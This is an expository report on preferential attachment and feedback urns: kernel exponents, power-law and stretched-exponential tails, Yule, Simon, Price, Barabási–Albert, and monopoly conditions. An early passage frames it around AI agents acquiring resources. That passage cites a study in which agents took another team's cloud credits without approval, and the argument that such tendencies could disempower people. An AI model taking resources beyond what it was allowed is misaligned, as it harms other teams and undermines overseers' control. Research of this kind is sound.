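# Linear, sublinear and superlinear preferential attachment, and which of them describes AI agents acquiring resources

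## Growing networks and the attachment kernel

Preferential attachment is a process in which things that already have a lot of something, such as citations, hyperlinks, customers or money, tend to receive more of it. Physicists and mathematicians mostly study it in growing networks, where newcomers arrive one after another and each links to an existing member. The more links a member has, the better its chance of getting the new one. The long-run result depends on how steeply that chance rises with the number of links. Even the leaders stay small if it rises slowly, but one member ends up with nearly everything if it rises fast enough. The border between these outcomes is exact proportionality, where twice the links means twice the chance. An exponent, defined below, measures the steepness.

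The known tendencies of AI agents to acquire resources are weak. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) counted shortcuts such as taking another team's cloud credits without approval in only 5.1% of 1,680 test runs. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy without any coordinated power-seeking by AI. If many agents lean slightly towards acquiring resources, the exponent determines whether the gains stay spread out or collect in one place.

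### Nodes, degrees and the kernel

A network is a set of nodes and the links that connect pairs of them. *Local network growth* (Vazquez, 2026) uses these standard terms. The degree of a node, written k, is the number of links it has. The degree distribution gives the fraction of nodes with each degree k.

Krapivsky and Redner, in *Organization of Growing Random Networks*, draw a small example with ten nodes. One node has degree 5, one has degree 3, two have degree 2, and the remaining six have degree 1. So the degree distribution is 60% at k = 1, 20% at k = 2, and 10% each at k = 3 and k = 5. (The degrees add up to 18 because there are nine links and every link has two ends.)

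At each step of the model, one new node arrives and links to one existing node, and nodes and links are never removed. The new node could be a scientific paper with a single reference or a web page with a single hyperlink. Real papers cite more than one earlier paper, and other versions of the model let each new node make several links.

That leaves open which old node gets the link, and this is the job of the attachment kernel, A(k): the relative chance that a node with degree k receives it. Dividing by the total over all N nodes turns relative chances into probabilities:

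P(node i receives the next link) = A(k_i) / [A(k_1) + A(k_2) + … + A(k_N)]

Multiplying the kernel by a constant changes nothing, since the constant cancels. Only the shape matters, and the usual choice of shape is a power,

A(k) = k^γ,

where γ is the kernel exponent. Doubling a node's degree multiplies its chance by 2^γ. At γ = 0 the degree makes no difference and every node has the same chance. At γ = 1 a node with four links is twice as likely to get the next one as a node with two, which is the example in Barabási's textbook Network Science. At γ = 2 it is four times as likely.

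A kernel is sublinear if γ is below 1, linear if γ = 1, and superlinear if γ is above 1. These names are still in use; *Preferential Attachment as a Simpliciality-Enforcing Mechanism in Hypergraphs* (2026) applies them to networks in which one link can join more than two nodes. The symbol for the kernel exponent varies between papers. That paper writes α, others write β, and Vazquez uses γ for the tail exponent, which this report calls ν and discusses below.

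A kernel describes where links land, and it need not describe how anybody chooses. Read literally, preferential attachment requires every newcomer to compare all the nodes in the network, and Vazquez objects that web pages, proteins and people don't do this. The book offers a local alternative, in which a newcomer lands on a random node, then steps to one of its neighbours and links there. A node with eight links can be reached this way from eight other nodes, so it collects new links faster than a node with one neighbour. The outcome is preferential attachment, even though no newcomer has looked up any node's degree. A measured kernel is therefore only weak evidence about motives.

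### Three nodes and one new link

Suppose that a newcomer can link to one of three nodes, which have 8, 2 and 1 links. With γ = 0.5 the kernel gives them weights of √8 ≈ 2.83, √2 ≈ 1.41 and 1. The weights add up to 5.24, so the first node gets the link with probability 2.83/5.24, or 54%. The same arithmetic for other exponents gives:

| γ | Node with 8 links | Node with 2 links | Node with 1 link |
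|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 27% | 19% |
| 1 | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 6% | 1% |

The first node is the most likely to receive the next link in every row except the top one. "The rich get richer" is therefore true for any γ above zero, so the phrase does little to distinguish the cases.

The first node's chance of getting the next link is better compared with its present share, which is 8 of the 11 links, or 73%. At γ = 1 the chance equals the share, so on average the share stays the same. At γ = 0.5 the chance is only 54%, so the node will probably still get the link, but its share should drift down. At γ = 2 the chance is 93% and the share should drift up, which raises the chance again at the next step. For any unequal set of holdings, the leader's chance is below its share when γ is less than 1 and above it when γ is more than 1.

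### What the tail of a distribution looks like

To understand a network with a million nodes, people look at its degree distribution, because they can learn little from a single step. They look especially at the tail, which covers the largest degrees.

Some quantities, such as human height, have distributions with almost no tail. Newman reports in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest adult man on record was 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. For American cities and towns, the ratio of the largest population to the smallest is at least 150,000. Most are small and a few are enormous, so the histogram has a long right tail.

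Tails differ in how fast they fall, and three kinds come up again and again in work on attachment kernels. An exponential tail falls as exp(−c·k), where c is a constant. A power-law tail falls as k^(−ν), where ν is the tail exponent. In between lies the stretched exponential, exp(−c·k^a) with a below 1, which is slower than an exponential but faster than any power law. To see how much the difference matters, take three imaginary networks in which one node in a thousand has at least 100 links, and ask how many nodes do much better than that:

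| Tail | At least 100 links | At least 400 links | At least 1,000 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10^12 | 1 in 10^30 |
| Stretched exponential, a = 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 3 billion |
| Power law, ν = 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

(The last row falls as k^(−2), although ν is 3. Counting all nodes with at least k links, instead of exactly k, lowers the exponent by one, as Newman explains.)

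Researchers usually tell these tails apart by plotting them with both axes logarithmic, so that equal steps along an axis multiply the value by the same factor. A power law is then a straight line, and its slope gives the exponent. Going from 10 links to 100 reduces the number of nodes by the same factor as going from 100 to 1,000. An exponential curves steeply downwards, because each tenfold increase in k makes its exponent ten times more negative. A stretched exponential also curves downwards, but more gently. If only the vertical axis is logarithmic, the exponential is a straight line and the other two flatten out as k grows.

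Krapivsky and Redner give exact formulas for two of the kernels. With γ = 0, the fraction of nodes with degree k is 2^(−k), an exponential. With γ = 1, it is 4/[k(k+1)(k+2)], which for large k falls as k^(−3), a power law. The average degree is 2 in both networks, since each new node brings one link with two ends. But in a network of a million nodes, the linear kernel produces about 200 nodes with 100 links or more, while with γ = 0 the best connected node has only about 20 links. Two thirds of the nodes in the linear network have a single link, compared with half when γ = 0. Kernels with γ strictly between 0 and 1 give stretched exponentials.

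Plotting the sizes of a real set of competitors mostly fails to reveal γ when γ is near 1. Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, report that the distribution over degrees from 1 to 1,000 hardly changes with γ between roughly 0.8 and 1. A stretched exponential can also look like a straight line on logarithmic axes over a long range, and according to Laherrere and Sornette, in *Stretched exponential distributions in Nature and Economy*, that range gets longer as the exponent a gets smaller. Sornette (2007), in *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems*, explains that this happens because the power law is a limiting case of the stretched exponential family, so a member of that family can approximate it as closely as one likes over any finite range.

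Statistical tests do not resolve the ambiguity. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) compares the candidate distributions on 24 data sets, and for city sizes, citations, wars and several others, both a power law and a stretched exponential remain plausible. A snapshot of node sizes is therefore poor evidence about the kernel, and observing which nodes gain new links is better.

### From links to percentage returns

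Nothing in the kernel formula requires k to count links. Let k be what an agent holds, in dollars or hours of computing time, and suppose that its expected gain over some period is proportional to k^γ. Dividing the gain by the holdings gives the return per unit held:

k^γ / k = k^(γ−1)

This is the percentage return. When γ is below 1, it falls as holdings grow. When γ is 1, it is the same for everyone, so an agent with a thousand dollars and an agent with a million both expect, say, 5%. When γ is above 1, the largest holder earns the highest percentage. In the three-node example with γ = 2, the leader expects 0.116 new links for each link it has, and the smallest node expects 0.014. With γ = 0.5, the leader expects 0.07 and the smallest node 0.19.

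Because holdings can differ by factors of thousands, an exponent only slightly above or below 1 can produce substantially different rates of return. At γ = 1.1, a fortune a thousand times larger earns about twice the percentage return (1,000^0.1 ≈ 2). If the small holder makes 4% a year, the large one makes 8%. At γ = 0.9, the large holder would make 2%.

Forbes and Grosskinsky (2021), in *A Study of UK Household Wealth through Empirical Analysis*, base their model on this relation. Each year, a household's wealth W changes by a return proportional to W^γ plus its savings from income, so the rate of return is proportional to W^(γ−1). Economists often call the case γ > 1 "increasing returns". Gottfried and Großkinsky (2024), in *Wages and Capital returns in a generalized Pólya urn*, list reasons why γ might exceed 1 for people: the rich can bear more risk, borrow more cheaply, get better information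 and invest in assets closed to everyone else.

In the linear case, equal percentage returns keep everybody's share steady on average in the three-node example, but in the model of Forbes and Grosskinsky the richest household's share tends to 100% in the long run even at γ = 1. Each household in that model draws one random return a year and applies it to its entire fortune, so a few good years compound and the gap never closes. When gains arrive one unit at a time, as links do, a large holder's luck averages out over many separate draws. Equal expected percentages therefore keep shares steady only if the luck is spread over many draws, and for a trading agent that stakes most of its capital on one position it would not be.

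### Newcomers or a fixed set of competitors

In the networks described so far, the number of competitors keeps growing, since every new node can collect links later. Many other contests have a fixed number of competitors, such as three cloud providers or ten agents in one market competing for each new customer. The standard model for these is the urn with feedback, in which each new unit goes to one of the competitors with probability proportional to F(k), where k is the number of units that competitor already holds.

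*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) uses the car market as an example. Buyers choose between engines that run on fuel, hydrogen or batteries. The more people have bought electric cars, the more charging stations there are, and the more attractive an electric car is to the next buyer. If the feedback function is F(k) = k^γ, it has the same form as the attachment kernel, and the outcome again changes at γ = 1. The competitors end up with equal shares if γ < 1, whatever they started with, while one of them eventually receives every new unit if γ > 1.

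At γ = 1, the urn and the growing network behave differently. In the urn, each competitor's share fluctuates and then settles at a value that depends on early luck, so a competitor that gets well ahead can keep a large share permanently. In a growing network it can't, because one end of every new link belongs to the newcomer and existing nodes compete only for the other end. Under the linear kernel, the largest node's degree grows as the square root of the number of arrivals, according to Network Science. After a million arrivals it has on the order of a thousand links, about a tenth of a percent of the total, and its share keeps shrinking as more nodes arrive. Since the exponent is the same in both settings, whether a leader can keep a large share depends on whether new competitors can enter.

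## 1925–1999: linear attachment and the power law

The linear kernel, γ = 1, is older than the study of large networks. Several researchers arrived at it between 1925 and 1999, most of them while trying to explain counts such as the number of species in each genus or the number of times each word occurs in a book.

### Species and words

In *A Mathematical Theory of Evolution*, Yule (1925) used the botanist J. C. Willis's counts of species per genus (a group of closely related species). Genera with one species are the most common, but a few have a hundred or so. Yule assumed that every species has the same small chance per unit of time of producing another species in its own genus. A genus with ten species therefore gains new ones ten times as fast as a genus with one. This is a linear kernel with species in place of links, and it requires no attraction towards large genera.

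New genera appear too, each starting with one species. Let s be the rate at which a species produces new species, and g the rate at which a genus produces new genera. In a rough version of the argument, Yule ignored luck. A genus of age T then has about e^(sT) species. The number of genera also grows exponentially, so most of them are young, and the number with age T is proportional to e^(−gT). Eliminating T leaves a power law for the size of a genus, with tail exponent

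ν = 1 + g/s

A full calculation with luck included gave the same exponent. For leaf beetles, Yule estimated s/g at 1.925, which makes ν about 1.52.

On logarithmic axes the real counts followed a straight line up to genera of about 30 species, or 100 in some groups, and then fell below it. Yule thought this was because evolution had not had enough time. He estimated that the average leaf beetle genus had doubled in size 6.28 times since the start. At that point 85 genera in 1,000 should have more than 50 species, compared with 116 after unlimited time. So a young process with an exactly linear kernel can produce a tail that bends downwards, as a sublinear kernel does.

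Yule assumed equal chances for every species for simplicity, though he conceded that this was unlikely. The counts are also uncertain, since taxonomists decide where one genus ends and the next begins. *Reading Yule in light of the history and present* (2024) lists inconsistent taxonomic practice among the problems biologists still have a century later.

*From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes* (Reed and Hughes, 2002) later generalised the idea. If things grow exponentially on average and are observed at random times, their sizes have a power-law tail. Growing at the same percentage rate for different lengths of time is enough to produce this tail, without any preference for the leaders.

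Simon (1955), in *On a class of skew distribution functions*, noticed similar distributions in word frequencies, papers per scientist, city sizes, incomes and Yule's genera. He conjectured that such different things could only have a probability mechanism in common. Ferrer i Cancho and Servedio restate his rule for words. Imagine someone writing a text one word at a time. With probability r, the next word is one that has not appeared before. Otherwise the writer picks a random place in the text so far and repeats the word found there. A word that has appeared 50 times occupies 50 places, so it is 50 times as likely to come next as a word that has appeared once. The tail exponent depends only on how often new words appear:

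ν = 1 + 1/(1 − r)

The exponent ν is 2.11 if one word in ten is new, 3 if one in two is new, and 6 if four in five are new. When new words appear more often, they take up places that old words would otherwise have filled, so fewer words become very common.

### Credit and citations

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described the same tendency in science, where famous researchers get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more and those who have little lose even that. Merton did not express the effect as a formula, so his account does not predict a particular tail for the distribution of credit.

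In 1965, Price counted the citations that papers received in a single year. About 35% of existing papers received none, 49% received one and only 1% received six or more. For large counts, the number of papers fell as a power law with an exponent of 2.5 or 3. Price did not yet know whether citations attract further citations, and he called for work on the question. His 1976 paper, *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, gave a formula for citations. It used only half of the verse in Matthew, in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose what they have. Under Price's formula, a paper that gets cited becomes more likely to be cited again, but a paper loses nothing when nobody cites it, because the absence of a citation is not an event.

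A strictly proportional rule fails for new papers, since a paper with no citations would have no chance of ever getting one. Price solved this by counting publication itself as the first citation, so a paper with n citations has a weight of n + 1. If the average paper receives c citations, the tail exponent comes out as

ν = 2 + 1/c

which is 3 when c = 1 and 2.1 when c = 10. Price noted that publication could also count for more or less than one citation. If it counts for h citations, the same calculation gives 2 + h/c. A larger head start for newcomers therefore makes the tail steeper, even though the rule is still linear.

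### Web pages, film actors and an exponent of 3

In 1999 two physicists, Barabási and Albert, arrived at the linear rule from maps of large networks. *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* named the rule preferential attachment and did not cite Yule, Simon, Merton or Price. In data on 212,250 film actors, linked if they had appeared in a film together, they found a power-law tail with ν = 2.3. For links pointing to web pages, ν was 2.1. The power grid of the western United States, with only 4,941 nodes, gave roughly 4, and earlier measurements of citations gave 3.

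The random network models of the time could not produce such tails. In the best known, by Erdős and Rényi, the number of nodes is fixed and every pair has the same chance of a link, so nodes with very many links are extremely rare. Barabási and Albert changed both assumptions by letting nodes keep arriving and making the kernel linear. Simulations of their model gave a power law with ν = 2.9 ± 0.1.

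Barabási, Albert and Jeong, in *Mean-field theory for scale-free random networks*, derive the exponent by replacing each node's random gains with their average, which physicists call a mean-field method. Suppose that every newcomer makes one link, and let t be the number of nodes so far. There are then about t links, so the degrees add up to 2t. A node with degree k gets the next link with probability k/(2t), so on average its degree grows at the rate

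dk/dt = k/(2t)

Dividing by k gives dk/k = dt/(2t), and integrating both sides gives ln k = ½ ln t plus a constant. The constant follows from the fact that a node has one link when it arrives. If it arrived as number t_i, then

k = (t/t_i)^(1/2)

The degree distribution follows from the nodes' ages. A node has more than k links if (t/t_i)^(1/2) > k, which means it arrived before node number t/k². Such nodes make up a fraction 1/k² of all t nodes. The fraction with degree close to k is the rate at which 1/k² falls as k increases, which is 2/k³, so ν = 3.

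The exponent is still 3 if each newcomer makes m links. A newcomer's own links count towards its degree, so in Price's terms its head start h is m. The average number of links received, c, is also m, so the exponent 2 + h/c is 3 for any m.

Ignoring chance does not affect the exponent, but it leads to an undercount of highly linked nodes. In a network of a million nodes, the mean-field formula predicts 100 nodes with more than 100 links, while the exact solution gives about 200. Some nodes that arrived too late to reach 100 links on average get there by chance.

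### The advantage of early arrival

According to the growth formula, degree depends only on the order of arrival. With one link per newcomer, it gives these averages for the oldest node and the hundredth:

| Nodes in the network | Links of the oldest node | Links of the 100th node | Oldest node's share of all links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

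The hundredth node always has a tenth as many links as the oldest one, and the gap between them widens from 9 links to 900. The oldest node keeps its lead even though its share of all links falls by a factor of ten each time the network grows a hundredfold. Barabási and Albert checked the growth rule by following two simulated nodes, added at steps 5 and 95. Both nodes' link counts grew roughly as the square root of time.

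Arriving early is an advantage only on average. Yule worked out how much genera of the same age should differ in size. When their average size has doubled from one species to two, half of them still have one species, a quarter have two, an eighth have three, and so on. An unlucky early arrival can easily end up behind a lucky later one. The linear rule also ignores quality, so a newcomer that is better than the leader gains nothing from being better.

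The leader's share shrinks faster when newcomers are more common. In Simon's model, the mean-field calculation gives a word's count as (t/t_i)^(1−r), where t is now the length of the text, so the first word's share of the text falls as t^(−r). After a million words, this average share is about 0.1% if half of all words are new, 25% if one in ten is new, and 87% if one in a hundred is new. The network model corresponds to r = ½, because newcomers take half of all link ends. All these cases have the same linear kernel, so measuring γ = 1 is not enough to predict whether a leader will dominate for a long time.

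If newcomers become rare enough, the early arrivals' share stops shrinking. In Yule's beetles, for example, species multiply faster than genera, so new genera make up an ever smaller fraction of the additions. With his estimate of s/g, the original genera together would still contain about 48% of all species after unlimited time.

### Removing growth or preference

Barabási and Albert also tested whether the power law needs both growth and preference, by simulating the model with one of them removed.

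Barabási and colleagues show that without preference (γ = 0), a node's degree grows only as the logarithm of time. If each newcomer adds one link, the oldest of a million nodes has about 15 links on average, compared with 1,000 under linear attachment. The tail of the degree distribution also becomes exponential.

To remove growth, they fixed the number of nodes at N and started with no links. At every step a random node makes a link, and the linear kernel sets each other node's probability of receiving it. The degrees look like a power law early on, but the differences between nodes fade. After t steps the degrees form a bell curve around an average of about 2t/N. After roughly N² steps, every node is linked to every other.

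The levelling in this version happens because only one end of each link goes to a node by preference, while the other end belongs to a node picked at random, rather than because the network doesn't grow. Each node therefore gains links at the rate k/(2t) + 1/N. The second term is the same for every node and adds up in proportion to t, whereas an early lead grows only as the square root of t and becomes negligible by comparison. In an urn with feedback at γ = 1, every unit goes by preference and the shares stay unequal, so a fixed number of competitors would not become equal just because nobody new can enter. Growth does seem to matter for the shape of the tail, though, because the urn doesn't produce a power law either.

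### What physicists believed in 1999

The model matched the data only loosely. It gives an exponent of 3 however many links each new node adds, while the measured exponents ranged from 2.1 to 4. Barabási and Albert proposed a variant in which a fraction p of the links is directed, which makes the exponent ν = 3 − p. This variant can reproduce the exponents for the web (p = 0.9) and the film actors (p = 0.7), but no value of p gives the power grid's exponent of 4.

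They had also assumed a linear kernel without measuring it, and their own simulations gave a power law only at γ = 1. Barabási and colleagues acknowledged that the kernel in real networks might not be linear, and suggested checking by comparing maps of the same network at different times. Researchers later examined whether real networks follow power laws at all.

Barabási and Albert called their model the first successful explanation of power laws in real networks. They argued that growth and preferential attachment are common to business, social and transport networks, so they expected power-law tails in many systems that nobody had yet mapped, including the genetic networks of living cells. They thought similar mechanisms could also explain social and economic inequality, as the inevitable result of many separate decisions that favour whoever is already most visible.

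## 1980–2023: feedback among a fixed number of competitors

In Barabási and Albert's simulations, only γ = 1 gave a power law. Probabilists and economists had already learned a good deal about other exponents by studying urns with feedback, where the number of competitors is fixed.

### The Pólya urn

The oldest model of this kind is the urn that Eggenberger and Pólya introduced in 1923 to study contagious diseases. It contains red and black balls. At each step, somebody draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. A colour with k balls comes up with probability proportional to k, so the feedback function F(k) = k is linear.

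Suppose the urn starts with one red ball and one black. The first draw is fair and leaves two balls of one colour and one of the other. The second draw picks the majority colour with probability 2/3, so after two draws the urn has three red balls and one black, two of each, or one red and three black, each with probability 1/3. *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback* (Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher, 2002) points out that every possible split is equally likely at any size. After a million draws, red is as likely to have about 2% of the balls as about 50%. Whatever red's share is by then, it will hardly change any more, because one more ball makes little difference to an urn that already holds a million.

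Early draws matter less when the urn starts with more balls. Red's final share has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points around one half if the urn starts with 10 balls of each colour, and about 1 point if it starts with 1,000 of each. For any number of colours, the final shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, which describes random divisions of a whole into parts. Its parameters are the starting numbers of balls.

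### Other feedback rules

Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980), in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, let the chance that the next ball added to an urn is red be any continuous function f(x) of red's current share x. They proved that the share always converges to a value where f(x) = x. The share drifts upwards where f(x) is larger than x, because red gets more than its share of the new balls, and downwards where f(x) is smaller. The share can settle at a point where f(x) = x if the slope of f there is below 1, because the drift then pushes it back after a small disturbance. If the slope is above 1, the drift makes the disturbance larger, and the share has zero probability of converging to that point.

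For two competitors with feedback k^γ,

f(x) = x^γ / [x^γ + (1 − x)^γ]

f(x) equals x at an even split, where its slope is γ. An even split is therefore stable if γ is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. At γ = 1, f(x) = x for every x, so nothing corrects or amplifies the effects of early luck.

Feedback rules other than a power can produce a permanent leader without a monopoly. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) describes a market with two products, in which each customer asks three randomly chosen earlier customers what they bought. With probability p the customer buys the product most of them bought, and otherwise buys the other one. An even split is stable as long as p is below 5/6. At p = 0.9, however, the shares settle at about 85% and 15%. The product with the smaller share never disappears, because one customer in ten goes against the majority.

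### Arthur's competing technologies

W. Brian Arthur made this kind of feedback known in economics. In his model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), people choose one after another between competing technologies, and the returns to each technology increase as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges, which are worth more to a railway if more of the connecting railways use them. A few early choices, made for whatever reason, can then decide which technology everybody uses later.

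*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) called this lock-in. Someone who knew everything about supply and demand still could not predict the winner, and ordinary taxes or subsidies would not easily dislodge it afterwards. The worse technology could win, since early luck can outweigh a difference in quality. Expectations can strengthen the effect, because people who care what others will choose later have a reason to pick the likely winner now.

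Economists were slow to accept the idea. The Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur* reports that four top journals turned the paper down over six years because increasing returns seemed rare and esoteric. Opinions changed when people noticed that many high-tech products become more useful as they gain users. Mitzenmacher and Spencer, in a draft of *A Scaling Result for Explosive Processes*, connect this to Metcalfe's law, which they loosely describe as a system's potential value growing faster than its number of users. If customers choose in proportion to that value, γ is above 1, but they don't have to choose that way. Gottfried and Grosskinsky concede that feedback functions are usually hypothetical and that researchers can hardly measure them in real systems.

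### A clock for each competitor

The slope at an even split suggests that γ = 1 is the border, but it isn't enough to determine whether the losing competitors keep gaining units. Mathematicians settle this with a technique called the exponential embedding. Oliveira and Spencer, in *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, trace the technique to Rubin, whose result Davis used for random walks. Khanin and Khanin later used it in a model of growing neurons.

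The method gives each competitor its own random clock. A competitor holding k units waits for its next one for a time drawn from an exponential distribution with rate F(k), so the average wait is 1/F(k). A competitor with a larger F(k) gets its next unit sooner on average, but not always.

Exponential waits have two useful properties. If several of them start together, the probability that a particular one ends first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. For competitor i this is

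F(k_i) / [F(k_1) + F(k_2) + … + F(k_A)]

where A is the number of competitors. This is the urn's rule for assigning the next unit. Exponential waits also have no memory: however long a wait has already lasted, the time still to go has the same distribution as at the start. So when one competitor gets a unit, the others are in the same position as if they had just begun waiting, and the formula applies again with the new holdings. Rubin's theorem follows: the order in which the clocks deliver units has the same probabilities as the order in the urn.

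This makes the problem much easier. In the urn, every unit that one competitor gets is a unit the others do not get, but the clocks run independently, so each competitor's progress depends only on its own waiting times and can be studied separately.

If γ = 2 and a competitor starts with one unit, its average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The sum of these infinitely many averages is only about 1.64, so the competitor gets infinitely many units in a finite time, which mathematicians call its explosion time.

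Suppose that competitor A explodes at time 1.3 and its only rival, B, at time 1.9. By time 1.3, A has received infinitely many units and B only finitely many, perhaps three. All the steps of the urn therefore take place before time 1.3. The urn never reaches the units that B's clock would deliver later, which Oliveira calls "ghost events" in *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*. From some step on, every real unit goes to A, so A has a strong monopoly. A tie between the explosion times has probability zero, so one competitor wins with probability one.

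With γ = 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so no competitor gains infinitely many units in a finite time. Each one eventually gets another unit, however far behind it is, so a strong monopoly is impossible.

### The condition for a strong monopoly

For identical competitors, the result depends only on the sum of the average waits. A strong monopoly is certain if

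1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + …

is finite, and has probability zero if the sum is infinite. One half of this is immediate, because a random time with a finite average is itself finite with probability 1. The other half needs a short argument, since a random time with an infinite average can still be finite. Let T be the total wait. The average of exp(−T) is the product of the factors F(k)/(F(k) + 1), one for each k, and this product is zero whenever the sum above is infinite. An average of zero is only possible if exp(−T) is always zero, which means that T is infinite.

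For F(k) = k^γ, the sum is finite exactly when the integral of x^(−γ) from 1 to infinity is finite. The integral is 1/(γ − 1) if γ is above 1, and infinite otherwise. So a strong monopoly is certain for any γ above 1, even 1.001, and impossible at γ = 1 or below.

"From some moment on" can mean after a very long time if γ is close to 1. Suppose that a rival's clock would explode one unit of time after the leader's. A competitor with k customers has, on average, roughly k^(1−γ)/(γ − 1) units of time left before its clock explodes. When the leader's clock explodes, the rival would therefore have only one or two customers if γ = 2, but about 10 billion if γ = 1.1. With γ = 1.1, the rival would keep winning customers until it reached that number, so no real market would ever reach the strong monopoly. The leader would still have a very large share much sooner. By the time it had a million customers,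 this rival would have about 35,000, and the leader's share would be about 97%.

In what Gottfried and Grosskinsky call a total monopoly, one competitor gets every new unit from the beginning. They show that this is rare under power feedback unless the competitors start out small. At γ = 2, the chance of a total monopoly is 54% if two competitors start with one unit each, but about 1 in 10^38 if they start with 100 each. Total monopolies are common only when the feedback grows exponentially. With F(k) = e^k and three competitors holding 6, 4 and 4 units, the leader has a 65% to 71% chance of winning every later unit.

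### Final shares of identical competitors

When there is no strong monopoly, every competitor keeps gaining, but their shares can still end up very unequal. The table gives the long-run results for competitors with the same feedback function.

| Feedback F(k) | Final shares | First place |
|---|---|---|
| k^γ with γ at most 1/2 | Equal | Keeps changing forever |
| k^γ with γ between 1/2 and 1 | Equal | Eventually stays with one competitor |
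| k | Random and lasting | Eventually stays with one competitor |
| k log k | One share tends to 100%, but the others keep gaining | Eventually stays with one competitor |
| k^γ with γ above 1 | One competitor gets every unit from some moment on | Eventually stays with one competitor |

Below γ = 1, shares can take a very long time to even out. For γ between 1/2 and 1, the distance from equality shrinks as n^(γ−1), where n is the number of units added. At γ = 0.9, the number of units has to grow a thousandfold to halve the distance. A company with 600 of the first 1,000 customers would on average still have about 55% of the first million. An observer could easily mistake this for the linear case, in which shares never even out.

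At γ = 1 the shares settle at random values drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. The feedback needs to be linear only for large holdings, so F(k) = k + 5 also gives random lasting shares. But the competitors must be equally attractive, because at γ = 1 a competitor with any fixed advantage ends up with a share of 100%.

Gottfried and Grosskinsky also studied feedback just above linear, where earlier work had left a gap. Their example is F(k) = k(log k)^β, which for positive β grows faster than k but more slowly than k^1.001 or any other power above 1. The sum of average waits is finite only if β is above 1. If β is above 0 but no more than 1, there is no strong monopoly, but one competitor's share still tends to 100%, which they call a weak monopoly.

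With k log k feedback and two competitors, the ratio between the logarithms of their holdings settles at a random value. If that value is 2, the loser holds about the square root of what the winner holds. When the winner has a million units, the loser has about a thousand, or 0.1% of the total. When the winner has a trillion, the loser has about a million, or 0.0001%. The loser's holdings grow without limit even as its share shrinks. With more competitors, one of the losers ends up with nearly everything the winner did not get.

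These cases would be hard to tell apart by measuring an exponent. On a plot with logarithmic axes, k log k has a slope of 1 + 1/log k, which is 1.07 at a million units and gets closer to 1 as k grows. A measured exponent of 1.07 could therefore mean a strong monopoly, a weak one or, if the measurement is slightly off, random lasting shares. All three results describe infinitely long runs, so in a real market, how fast shares drift may matter more than where they would end up.

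### How large a lead is enough

When γ is above 1, one competitor must win, and the clocks can be used to estimate which one. Suppose γ = 2 and two competitors have 10,041 and 9,959 units. A competitor with k units has an average time to explosion of about 1/k, with a variance of about 1/(3k³).

The leader's average explosion time is shorter by 1/9,959 − 1/10,041, or about 8.2 × 10^(−7), which is about one standard deviation of the difference between the two random times. Each explosion time is a sum of many small independent waits, so the difference is approximately normally distributed, and the leader explodes first with a probability of about 84%. With 10,082 units against 9,918, the leader is ahead by about two standard deviations and the probability is about 98%.

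The same calculation works for any γ above 1. If two competitors hold

N + λ√(N/(4γ − 2)) and N − λ√(N/(4γ − 2))

units, the leader's chance of monopoly tends to Φ(λ) as N grows, where Φ(λ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below λ. Mitzenmacher, Oliveira and Spencer (2004), in the published version of *A Scaling Result for Explosive Processes*, extended this to many other feedback functions. The approximation is good even for small markets. For γ = 2 and 104 units against 96, Mitzenmacher and Spencer calculated a probability of 83.6% numerically, and the formula gives 83.7%.

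The lead needed for a given chance of winning grows only as the square root of the market's size, so it shrinks as a share of the market. For an 84% chance of winning at γ = 2, the leader needs 52% of a market of 200 units, 50.2% of a market of 20,000, and 50.02% of a market of 2 million. A competitor that is clearly behind in a large market is very unlikely to catch up. Oliveira and Spencer proved that, for a fixed starting share below one half, the chance of a comeback falls exponentially with the initial number of units.

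This limits Arthur's claim about prediction. If identical technologies start with one user each, nobody can do better than guess which will win. But if γ is 2 and stays there, almost all the randomness occurs early, so someone who first looks at the market when it has 20,000 users and sees one technology at 51% can name the winner with near certainty.

### When the leader can still be overtaken

If γ is below 1, the shares approach equality, but one competitor can still always be slightly ahead. Whether first place keeps changing depends on a different sum.

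Consider two competitors and the time each of them takes to go from k units to k + 1. The two waits have the same average, and each has a variance of 1/F(k)². At each size, the gap in clock time between the competitors therefore changes by a random amount with a variance of 2/F(k)². If the sum

1/F(1)² + 1/F(2)² + 1/F(3)² + …

is finite, all the later changes together are limited, and the gap settles at some value. From then on, the same competitor reaches every new size first. If the sum is infinite, the gap wanders like a random walk and changes sign again and again, and first place changes with it.

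For F(k) = k^γ, the terms are 1/k^(2γ), so the sum is finite if γ is above 1/2. At γ = 0.75, for example, one competitor eventually leads forever, although the competitors' shares approach equality. Its lead in units keeps growing, roughly as n^0.75, but the total number of units grows faster.

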